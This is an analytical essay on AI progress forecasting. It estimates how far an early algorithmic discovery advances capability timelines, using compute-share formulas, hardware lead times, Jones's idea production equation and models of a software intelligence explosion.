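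The commenter's best reply was that Anthropic did more than change when events happened. One more serious competitor makes others more likely to invest, and some of those investments might otherwise never have happened. The three-month limit doesn't apply to those, because they would not have happened later anyway. They can also speed up progress for as long as the extra competitors remain. If Anthropic's presence made the field 5% faster over five years, that alone would bring progress forward by almost three months, about the low end of the commenter's guess, even if Anthropic had not brought any product release forward. Karnofsky had worried about effects of this kind in mid-2022. By the time he wrote about careful AI companies in 2023, ChatGPT was already out, and he thought one more company would add much less to the race than it would have the year before.

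## Why an early idea may have to wait for chips and data centres

Ignoring hardware, the whole three-month advance carries through to the final capability if every later step depends on the early idea. But progress in AI also comes from a growing supply of compute, and a data centre due to open in October 2027 will probably open then even if somebody finds a better training method in 2026. The early idea could bring every later algorithm forward without changing when the chips arrive.

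### Algorithms ahead, chips on time

Suppose every algorithm from now on arrives earlier by a time Δ, while compute grows on its original schedule. Let g_A be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and g_C the growth rate of compute. Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so tripling every year is a rate of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by compute, so it grows at g_A + g_C.

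On any date, the field now has the algorithms it would otherwise have had Δ later, which puts its effective compute ahead by a factor of e^(g_A × Δ). The time it would otherwise have needed to grow by that factor is

time gained = Δ × g_A ÷ (g_A + g_C)

The fraction is the algorithms' share of total growth. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and compute quadruples, that share is 44%, and a three-month advance shrinks to 1.3 months.

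Both rates need updating. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for algorithmic progress. With these two rates, the algorithms' share is 59% and the gain is 1.8 months.

The algorithmic rate is much less certain than the compute rate, partly because researchers measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found about 1.6-fold progress a year with data and model size held fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models, that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might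 Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk group, gives the highest of these estimates. It tracked the model that had reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far.

| What the estimate measures | Growth per year | Algorithms' share | Three months become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress at fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 23% | 0.7 months |
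| Pretraining efficiency, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 38% | 1.1 months |
| All software progress, including data | 10× | 59% | 1.8 months |
| Cost of catching up with earlier models | 60× | 72% | 2.2 months |

The last row probably overstates the rate for the leaders, since followers can cut their costs by training on the leaders' outputs. In the other rows, the gain ranges from three to eight weeks.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) offers a cross-check because it splits compute growth into two parts: compute per dollar, which grows 1.5-fold a year, and investment, which grows 2.5-fold. Multiplying these by threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency gives about elevenfold in all. The algorithms' share is then 45%. If investors also brought their spending forward by three months, only the trend in chip prices would stay on its original schedule, and the gain would rise to 2.5 months. The result therefore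 depends heavily on whether spending keeps to its old dates.

When growth in compute slows, an algorithmic lead is worth more time, because the field advances more slowly and needs longer to make up the same lead. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and expects them to reach a sensible limit of nine months by around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing replaced that source of growth, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year and algorithms' share of progress would rise from 59% to 64%.

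All of these figures are for a case where every later algorithm comes early. The running example is a single idea, worth 1.24 months of trend, that stops mattering on its replacement date unless it also helps researchers find later ideas. If it does help, the share rule limits what it could achieve through them while the chips stay on schedule.

### Faster now, slower later

Christiano arrived at a similar fraction in 2023 without a formula. He thought it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring overall timelines forward by only half a year. Investors raise their spending gradually, chips improve at their own pace, people need time to train for the field, and companies need time to build products. More impressive AI can speed all of this up, but by less than a year.

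His figure of one half is a guess, and it is probably close to the 44% and 59% above partly by luck. He counted more slow processes than the share rule does, which lowers the fraction, but he also let them speed up somewhat, which raises it.

He imagined that somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, ten years early. He thought the field might then have reached its 2023 level by 2018, five years early. By that point it might also have been moving more slowly, because researchers would already have used up the easiest ideas and their training runs would already have been large.

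The reason is overhang, the unused potential that builds up while one ingredient is missing. If an idea comes late, chips and trained people accumulate in the meantime, and whoever finds the idea can put them all to use at once. Finding it earlier leaves less unused potential for a later jump. Christiano therefore thought that faster progress now tends to cause slower progress later. He added that if a later year were worth twice as much as a present one, losing a year now and gaining half a year later would break even. Even so, he thought faster progress in 2023 was probably harmful on balance.

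A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies technological trends, was more cautious. In data on AI and other technologies, the group had not seen progress slow after a large advance, as it would if the field returned to its underlying trend. This is a reason not to treat the lost half-year as guaranteed, but the work was unpublished and used a small dataset without rigorous statistics. Most of the technologies were also still improving exponentially, so the finding is weak evidence about fields that are running out of easy ideas.

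The size of the overhang depends on what is scarce. If laboratories have idle chips because they lack a method for using them, a late idea can catch up almost completely within one training run. If chips are also scarce, there is little unused compute for a late idea, but an early one would have had little to use either.

### How long new hardware takes

An early idea can persuade a company to buy more hardware, so the chips do not stay on their old schedule for ever. They do stay on it for as long as new hardware takes to arrive. Epoch AI estimated this lead time, from planning a project to deploying the resulting model, for different sizes of investment:

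| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

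Lead times grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI therefore expected the growth of compute to slow, with a trillion-dollar cluster arriving around 2035 instead of 2030. It said the effect might be only half as strong.

Construction in 2026 mostly fits these lead times. The November dashboard gives about 2.1 years to build a site that draws a gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million American homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for individual sites. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show land clearing or building work. The lead time from the decision to build must be longer, because companies first spend months on finance and planning.

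Companies can build data centres faster than the lead times in the table suggest. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, in 122 days. The lead-time estimates assumed that Meta's Hyperion site would open in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to have the computing power of 3.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by January 2028. Other projects are never finished. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a report in The Economist that local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

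The predicted slowdown had not appeared in the largest sites by mid-2026. Since August 2024, the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Scheduled growth looks slower. Colossus 2, the largest site in November 2026, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. A Google site with 2 million is due to take the record in October 2027, followed by two larger sites, the last of which is Hyperion with 3.7 million. That is growth of about 2.2-fold a year over fourteen months, and Epoch AI considers delays more likely than early openings. But the largest site isn't necessarily the largest training run, because a company can link several sites together or divide one between several jobs.

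When a threshold is less than two years away, companies have already started building most of the big sites that will matter, so the share rule is a fair approximation. An early idea could still affect what they build for a threshold five years away, so more of its advance could carry over.

Chip supply constrains a single company less than it constrains the whole field. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. A company with a promising idea can move some of its experimental chips to a larger run within weeks. It can also rent more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world's total supply because they have been taking a larger share of it. Within a few years that share may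 be too large to keep rising quickly, and their growth would then depend on how many chips the world makes.

### If a company lost access to new chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so a Chinese company can have plenty of ideas and still be short of hardware. Suppose, as an illustration, that Moonshot released a major model every six months and then lost all access to new chips, while its researchers kept finding better algorithms at the same rate.

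If each release is a similar step forward and algorithms supply half of the company's progress, the share rule implies that the gap between releases would double to a year. With the 59% share worked out above, it would grow to about ten months. The real delay could be longer, because a company that rents its chips might also lose some of its existing compute, leaving less for experiments.

Chinese hardware could make up only part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. That is equivalent to about 105,000 H100s, the size of the first Colossus in September 2024.

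Longer gaps between releases would also make the effect of an early idea more uneven, for the same reason as with a yearly government budget. Having an idea three months early would still bring the capability forward by three months on average, but three out of four early ideas would make no difference if releases were a year apart, compared with one out of two if they were six months apart.

### Ideas that pay only at large scale

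The transformer's growing lead over the LSTM casts doubt on the share rule's assumption that better algorithms are equally useful on any amount of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured that lead on small language models and extended the curves to larger ones. They estimated a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017, when the transformer appeared, and 352 for an early version of the transformer at 2023 scale.

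The switch to transformers thus became more valuable as compute grew, even without further improvements to the design. So did a correction to how developers chose the size of their models. An influential 2020 recipe had led them to make models too large for the amount of training data. The corrected "Chinchilla" recipe of 2022 hardly mattered at the scales where researchers had tested the old one, but it cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake lasted two years because finding it took a series of very expensive training runs, and because it wasted little compute until runs became huge.

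On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct between 2012 and 2023. Together, the smaller improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. However, their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the LSTM curve by about five powers of ten. A small error in the curve's slope would change those figures a lot, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the factor of 352.

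Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* used a version of these results to separate the effect of new ideas from that of growing compute. With the actual growth in compute, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025. With compute held at 10^18 operations, it would have doubled about every 13 months. Only the slower rate measures what early algorithms can do on unchanged chips, so it should replace g_A in the numerator of the share rule, while total growth in the denominator stays the same. If compute grows fivefold a year, having algorithms three months early then brings a capability forward by about three weeks instead of 1.3 months. The correction would be smaller if compute were fixed closer to the frontier.

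Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms help only while A is below T. If both are at 100 when a laboratory finds the example idea, A rises to 150, but capability doesn't change that day because T is still 100. If compute grows fivefold a year, T takes three months to reach 150, and the idea can't deliver its full factor of 1.5 until then. Somebody else would have found the idea by that date anyway, so the benefit of the early discovery grows gradually over the three months and ends when it reaches its full size.

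If an idea is useless until larger machines exist, the useful part of its advance is Δ − w, where w is the wait for those machines, or zero if w is longer than Δ. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that reduces the memory a transformer needs. Its inventor tested it mainly on small models, for which memory was not a serious problem. It became important only with much larger models, such as PaLM and Falcon, so finding it three months earlier would probably have gained nothing.

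This also reduces the effect of obscure ideas, which accounted for most of the average wait for a replacement. Forethought argues that ideas of this kind become easier to notice as compute grows, and that even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM in 2026. If the machines that make an idea useful also make it obvious, its replacement date will come soon after those machines arrive. Finding an idea three years early might then bring its use forward by only a few months.

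Researchers may have found so many ideas that need large amounts of compute because they expected compute to keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility as an objection to their own extreme model. A field with a fixed supply of chips would have much more reason to look for methods that work on small runs, and might find plenty of them. If so, algorithms depend less on new hardware than past data suggest.

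### Ideas that work on existing chips

The example idea saves a third of the compute at every scale, so a laboratory can use it in its next training run without building anything. Josephson and his colleagues found real improvements of this kind. Three of them, combined on a model of 165 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, gave as much benefit as 3.5 times the compute. Even the transformer, the clearest case of an idea that gains from scale, beat the LSTM severalfold in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest experiments.

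A company can get far with limited hardware, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V3. It trained the model in 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, while Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours on the stronger H100 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. But Josephson notes that the most important of DeepSeek's methods work best at large scale, so the company still needed a substantial cluster to benefit from them.

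Adjusting software to a particular chip can speed up training without new hardware, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that these savings run out quickly because tuning cannot push a chip beyond its rated speed. One such improvement, FlashAttention, made some training set-ups three times as fast. The post estimates that post-transformer improvements to the core learning algorithm add up to less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Its author admits having no experience training language models, and the estimate leaves out better data, which may well be the largest source of savings.

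Reasoning models are the best recent evidence that progress need not wait for chips. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. *The least understood driver of AI progress* noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and gave better data as the most likely reason. Forethought suspects that reasoning training also works better at large scale, but knows of no conclusive test.

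An idea like the running example matters more when new hardware is slow to arrive. With it, the 1.5 million H100s of Colossus 2 would do the work of 2.25 million, more than the next record site is due to have in October 2027. If compute stopped growing for a while but algorithms kept improving tenfold a year, the idea would be worth 2.1 months of progress instead of 1.24.

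## How growing research effort erodes a head start

The share rule assumes that a field with better algorithms today will also have every later algorithm early. But later algorithms come from later research, and a good idea in 2026 does not by itself add researchers or chips in 2028. If research effort keeps growing on its old schedule, the head start shrinks, and a standard equation from economics gives how fast.

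### The equation for producing ideas

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. E is research input, which can mean researchers, the compute they use for experiments, or both. The constant θ sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ measures the returns to more input. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 they are only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A to get the growth rate:

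g_A = θ × E^λ ÷ A^β

At β = 0.3, every tenfold gain in efficiency halves the growth rate that the same research effort can produce, so steady growth needs more and more input. The growth rate stays constant only if E^λ grows exactly as fast as A^β. On this steady path

λ × g_E = β × g_A

The ratio λ ÷ β is r, the returns to software research. When r is 1, efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

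### How fast a lead fades

Take two histories with the same research input in every year, one of which starts with slightly better algorithms. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, solve the equation by collecting the terms in A on one side, which gives

d(A^β)/dt = β × θ × E^λ

The right-hand side no longer contains A, so A^β rises by the same amount in both histories and the gap between them in A^β stays constant.

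A fixed gap matters less and less as A^β grows. Write x for the lead in log efficiency, which is ln A in the history with the head start minus ln A in the other. When the lead is small, the gap in A^β is about β × A^β × x. That product stays constant while A^β grows at the rate β × g_A, so x has to shrink at the same rate:

x(t) = x(0) × e^(−β × g_A × t)

On the steady path, β × g_A equals λ × g_E, and the lead shrinks at this rate. If research input quadruples every year and λ = 0.5, the rate is 0.5 × ln 4 = ln 2 per year, so the lead halves every year.

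The reason is that a head start amounts to a fixed quantity of research, which one history has already done and the other still has to do. As research effort grows, the field gets through that quantity faster. In the example it works twice as fast each year, so after two years researchers do in a week what once took a month. If the algorithms start Δ ahead, the lead in time that remains is

Δ × (E at the start ÷ E now)^λ

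whatever the value of β. Multiplying this by the algorithms' share of progress corrects the share rule. The 1.8 months gained from having all algorithms three months early then fall to 27 days for a threshold one year away and 13 days for a threshold two years away.

The example idea starts with a smaller lead, 1.24 months of trend, which would shrink to 19 days after a year and 9 days after two. These figures are probably too high, because the equation has no replacement date and treats an early idea as research that nobody else has to do. That is right if the rivals who would have found the idea three months later use the time they save to find something new. In the simplest world of the first section, they save no time, and the lead is gone after three months. The example is probably closer to that world, because looking for one training method takes only a small part of the field's effort.

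### Leads that do not fade

If β is zero, ideas never get harder to find and the lead in log efficiency lasts forever. A field that is 1.5 times as efficient today as it would have been without the head start will still be 1.5 times as efficient in ten years. But progress accelerates as research input grows, so the field without the head start would need less and less time to gain that factor of 1.5.

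If research input is constant, the lead in time lasts, and every later discovery comes Δ early, as in the strict chain of ideas. If β is above zero, progress slows as ideas get harder, so a three-month lead corresponds to a smaller and smaller difference in efficiency.

A permanent increase in research input has a more lasting effect than an early idea. If one history has 10% more input every year than another, its efficiency ends up 1.1^r times as high, or 10% higher when r is 1, and stays that far ahead. If an early idea attracted lasting extra investment, that investment would count as a permanent increase in input.

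### A slowdown in compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the same equation to work out what happens if compute growth slows. They took E to be experimental compute alone, assuming that a shortage of compute, rather than of people, limits research. They also assumed that a model's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, and that training and experimental compute grow in proportion.

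Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months while compute grew at a steady rate. In the model, these trends imply that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon, because slower growth in compute also means slower progress in algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They project that AI systems will complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the old trend implies. Easier milestones are delayed less, because the field reaches them before the slowdown or soon after it begins.

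Counting researchers as a separate input hardly changes these delays, since halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The delays are much longer if extra compute does less for the time horizon at larger scales, with week-long tasks at 50% reliability slipping by seven years instead of two. To check the basic relationship, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as the theory predicts, with some levelling off at the highest levels of compute, but they did not consider evidence from two families decisive. Progress up to 2026 cannot test the forecast because the predicted slowdown comes later.

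In this model, an early idea that brings no extra compute has no lasting effect on AI capabilities. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency always returns to r × g_E. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this return "on the order of months", and a small lead fades at the same rate. With the slope they estimated, the example idea would lengthen the time horizon by about 20% on the day a laboratory used it, which equals just under two months of progress on the seven-month doubling trend. If the lead halves every year, about two weeks of it remain after two years.

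The projected delays run to years because they keep growing for as long as compute grows more slowly. A slowdown would also make early ideas matter for longer. If research input doubled each year instead of quadrupling, the half-life of a lead would rise from one year to two.

### Evidence on λ and β

Most of the evidence is about r, the ratio of the two exponents. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated it from the growth of OpenAI's compute and staff. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, so research input grew about 3.2-fold a year while algorithmic efficiency grew threefold, which makes r about 0.95. Cunningham and colleagues also estimated r at roughly 1, because efficiency and research input both tripled each year. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, r is about 2.

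The value of r does not determine how long a lead lasts. If research input triples every year, a lead takes more than three years to halve when λ and β are both 0.2, but less than eight months when both are 1, even though r is 1 in both cases.

To estimate λ and β separately, researchers need data in which effort and results did not rise together. When both grow exponentially, researchers can estimate only the ratio of λ to β. Erdil and colleagues had this problem with American productivity data from 1948 to 2014. The correlation between productivity and the number of researchers was 0.974, so 67 years of data carried about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations. The team could not rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that this measure of research effort had no effect on productivity.

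The best case Erdil and colleagues had was Stockfish, an open-source chess program. The number of tests its contributors ran each day rose and fell between 2013 and 2024, and they had 255 measurements of the program's strength. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, with standard errors below 0.1. On these estimates, doubling the number of tests made progress about 31% faster.

This is decent evidence about Stockfish, but contributors may have run more tests when improvements looked likely, which would distort the estimate of λ. The case also casts doubt on the figures for AI, because two methods give very different values of r for Stockfish. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of testing, as the OpenAI estimate does with its own data, gives 2.4, while the full statistical model gives 0.82.

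Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each of four fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software. Their central estimates of λ ranged from 1.3 to 2.1, with very wide intervals (for computer vision, the 90% interval was 0.29 to 6.0). These central estimates are weak evidence of λ's true value, because the statistical method started from a median guess of 1 and had little data with which to update it. Values above 1 are also hard to believe, since they would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubled the pace of progress.

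Modellers therefore have to pick a number. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses 0.4 for software research, but its documentation uses 0.14 to calculate another parameter. The choice matters a lot. The table starts from a three-month lead in all algorithms, worth 1.8 months under the share rule, and assumes that research input triples every year.

| λ | Where the value comes from | Half-life of the lead | Gain left after two years | Gain left after five years |
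|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | The lower figure in *GATE* | 4.5 years | 1.3 months | 25 days |
| 0.39 | Stockfish | 19 months | 23 days | 6 days |
| 1 | No loss from crowding | 8 months | 6 days | 5 hours |

The growth of research input is uncertain too. Ho and Whitfill point out that counting only OpenAI's own staff and compute omits the academic research it builds on, which has probably grown more slowly. Language models also use ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. If total input has grown more slowly than threefold a year, leads last longer than in the table. Jones also designed the equation for economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year. Nobody has shown that it still works when inputs triple every year, let alone when AI systems do the research.

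### Shares of past progress are not causes

Laboratories get much of their algorithmic progress by spending compute on experiments, so estimates of how much algorithms and compute each contributed to past progress cannot show what would happen to algorithms if compute stopped growing. Even if algorithms supplied half of past progress, it would not follow that a ban on larger training runs would leave half the old pace and double the time to any threshold. That conclusion assumes that algorithms would keep improving at their old rate without growth in compute. The same objection applies to the share rule when it keeps algorithms on their old trend while compute slows down.

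The idea equation predicts that if research input stopped growing, algorithmic progress would continue for a long time, but much more slowly. Suppose efficiency improves tenfold a year, research input grows fourfold a year and λ is 0.5. If research input then stops growing, efficiency improves 5.8-fold in the first year, 3.1-fold in the second and 2.3-fold in the third.

A ban on very large training runs would have a weaker effect, because laboratories could still run more small experiments every year. How much weaker depends on what laboratories can learn from small experiments. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

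Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how each company's mix of staff and compute changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. When they counted raw compute, staff and compute were good substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments of nearly frontier size a company could afford, the two were almost perfect complements, so extra staff would achieve almost nothing without extra experiments. They had only 27 data points and had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute.

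One way to measure research input is to count experiments of nearly frontier size. By this measure, input would have been roughly constant if research compute and training compute grew at the same rate, because the compute needed for each experiment would have grown as fast as the compute available for research. Steady algorithmic progress on constant input implies a β close to zero, in which case a three-month lead in algorithms would not fade.

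This is probably too extreme, because researchers find real improvements on small models. But if large experiments matter even partly, effective research input has grown more slowly than the raw figures for chips and staff, and a head start in algorithms lasts longer than the table suggests.

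## What changes when AI systems do the research

In the previous section's equation, research effort grows independently of AI progress. That assumption fails once AI systems do a large part of the research. A better algorithm then gives a company more AI researchers, or more capable ones, so part of a head start can last.

### Research effort that grows with software

Take the extreme case, in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research input E is proportional to efficiency A. The growth rate of efficiency becomes

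g_A = θ × A^(λ−β)

Higher efficiency adds researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by A^λ, but it also means the easier ideas are gone, which divides the growth rate by A^β. On fixed hardware, progress accelerates if r = λ ÷ β is above 1. If r is exactly 1, efficiency keeps growing at a steady exponential rate. If r is below 1, growth slows but doesn't stop.

Each doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the last. With β = 0.6 and r = 1.2, λ is 0.72 and the exponent λ − β is 0.12, so each doubling takes about 8% less time than the one before. If the first took three months, the equation would fit infinitely many doublings into just over three years. Real software must eventually hit a limit, so serious models add a ceiling. But for most of those three years the acceleration would be quite gentle, contrary to what most people imagine when they hear that r is above 1.

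### How much of an early idea's advance survives

This equation doesn't depend on the date, so a history that is a month ahead of another stays exactly a month ahead. Its lead in capability can still grow. When software efficiency improves tenfold a year, a month's lead makes software 1.2 times as efficient. If progress later runs eight times as fast, the same lead makes it 4.6 times as efficient, which could matter a great deal to a rival company.

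The running example starts with less than a permanent lead, because someone else finds the idea three months later. All that can last is the extra progress that better AI researchers make in the meantime. Suppose the idea multiplies efficiency by m, and Δ is short enough that the growth rate g would otherwise hardly change. With the idea, efficiency grows at g × m^(λ−β) for a time Δ. Without it, efficiency grows at g. When the idea arrives in the second history too, the first is still ahead in log efficiency by

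Δ × g × (m^(λ−β) − 1)

Both histories now grow at g × m^(λ−β). Dividing the gap by that rate turns it into time, and dividing by Δ gives

pass-through = 1 − m^−(λ−β)

This is the earlier formula for linked ideas, 1 − b ÷ a, where a is the pace of research with the idea and b the pace without it. At an exponent of 0.12, a 1.5-fold idea keeps about 5% of its advance and a tenfold idea about 24%. A three-month advance therefore brings later thresholds forward by four days in the running example and by 22 days for the tenfold idea. These gains are small, but they last beyond the replacement date, when the five-week lead in the simplest world ends.

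The formula assumes that a single variable, A, describes both how efficient the software is and how much research it can do. The example idea fits this assumption only loosely. It reduces the compute needed to train a model but not the compute needed to run one, so it helps research by making experiments less compute-intensive and the next model smarter, rather than by allowing more copies of the present model to run. The formula still holds despite the lag before the next model is ready, because the lag delays both histories equally.

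The formula also assumes that nothing depends on the calendar date. If experimental compute is a separate input that grows on its own schedule, the surviving lead is multiplied by (compute at the start ÷ compute now)^κ, where κ is compute's exponent in the equation. With κ at 0.3 and compute growing fivefold a year, 62% of the lead remains after one year and 38% after two.

The final assumption is that the idea would arrive anyway, on a fixed date and with the same factor m, but AI researchers would probably make it arrive sooner.

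Another assumption behind β is that any rise in efficiency, whatever its cause, immediately makes every other idea harder to find. A lucky shortcut in training might instead leave other ideas as hard to find as before. In that case β drops out and the pass-through is 1 − m^−λ, which is 25% for the running example instead of 5%. The choice between these versions matters more than most of the disputes about r.

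### Forethought's model of a software explosion

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more hardware. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates one that starts when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, and the company's compute stays fixed from then on.

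The simulation needs an estimate of how much faster software progress becomes on the day AI systems replace human researchers. Five AI researchers gave answers that imply a speed-up of roughly tenfold when asked about the total effect, and 28-fold when asked about each source of speed separately. A simple economic calculation gives 15-fold. Forethought used a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements by then.

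Whether progress then speeds up further depends on r. Because compute is fixed, r counts only labour here, so it is smaller than in the previous section, where people and compute grew together. Forethought's median values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25 give a ratio of 2.4, but labour supplies only half of research input, so r is 1.2. By the same reasoning, the estimates of about 1 that other researchers drew from OpenAI's growth would fall to 0.5 or less on fixed hardware, so there would be no explosion.

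Forethought reached 1.2 by starting from data on computer vision and adjusting them:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms make AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous | 2.8 |
| Methods applied after the main training run add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
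| Researchers can no longer look for ideas that need larger machines | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The result depends mostly on the second step, without which r would end at about 0.6. Forethought doubled its estimate in that step as a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Using 1.7 instead would make the final r almost exactly 1. Forethought treats values of r from 0.4 to 3.6 as possible, and gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump, at least for a while.

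Software also has to have room to improve. Forethought guessed that it could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before reaching its limits. It based this mostly on how efficiently people learn compared with AI training, and on how much better than people a learner could be. Its simulations gave a 57% chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year, and an 18% chance of fitting in at least ten. A year of progress here means the combined progress from compute and software in a recent year. Forethought advises against trusting more than one significant figure.

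For an early idea, these parameters give the following pass-through. They use Forethought's measure of how much the pace rises when labour doubles, which is λ multiplied by labour's share of research input:

| Assumptions | Exponent | 1.5-fold idea | Tenfold idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8, other values at Forethought's medians | −0.075 | −3% | −19% |
| Forethought's medians, r = 1.2 | 0.05 | 2% | 11% |
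| β = 0.6 and r = 1.2, as above | 0.12 | 5% | 24% |
| Top of Forethought's ranges, r = 3.6 | 0.43 | 16% | 63% |

The two middle rows have the same r, but one pass-through is more than twice the other. In the top row, finding the idea early slightly delays later thresholds, because other ideas become harder to find three months sooner and the improved AI researchers don't make up for it. That result is hard to believe, which is another reason to doubt how the equation uses β. Even in the bottom row, the example idea brings later thresholds forward by only about two weeks. So even if a software explosion would greatly speed up AI progress, not every small discovery before it would be important.

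### Would a shortage of chips stop it?

Forethought's simulation lets extra labour raise the pace of research without limit, even when compute is fixed. Epoch AI objected that researchers learn what works by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) restates the objection with a standard production function from economics:

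Y = [0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, and all three equal 1 today. The parameter ρ measures how well labour can substitute for compute. When ρ is below zero, the pace cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however much labour there is.

Epoch AI pointed to American manufacturing, where economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of 0.7. That corresponds to ρ = −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that if AI research were similar, an explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved even tenfold. Forethought thinks the right value lies between −0.2 and 0. The formula gives these speeds, before any allowance for crowding or for ideas getting harder to find:

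| ρ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 (Epoch AI's example) | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 (Forethought's lower value) | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 (Forethought's upper value) | 30 | 1,000 | None |

Epoch AI's example and Forethought's lower value differ by only a factor of two at the moment of full automation, but the two ends of Forethought's own range differ by much more once labour has grown a millionfold.

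Forethought offers several reasons for a higher ρ. The manufacturing estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, and nobody knows whether the formula holds when labour grows a thousandfold. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Over longer periods, firms reorganise production around whichever inputs are plentiful, and estimates of ρ rise towards zero.

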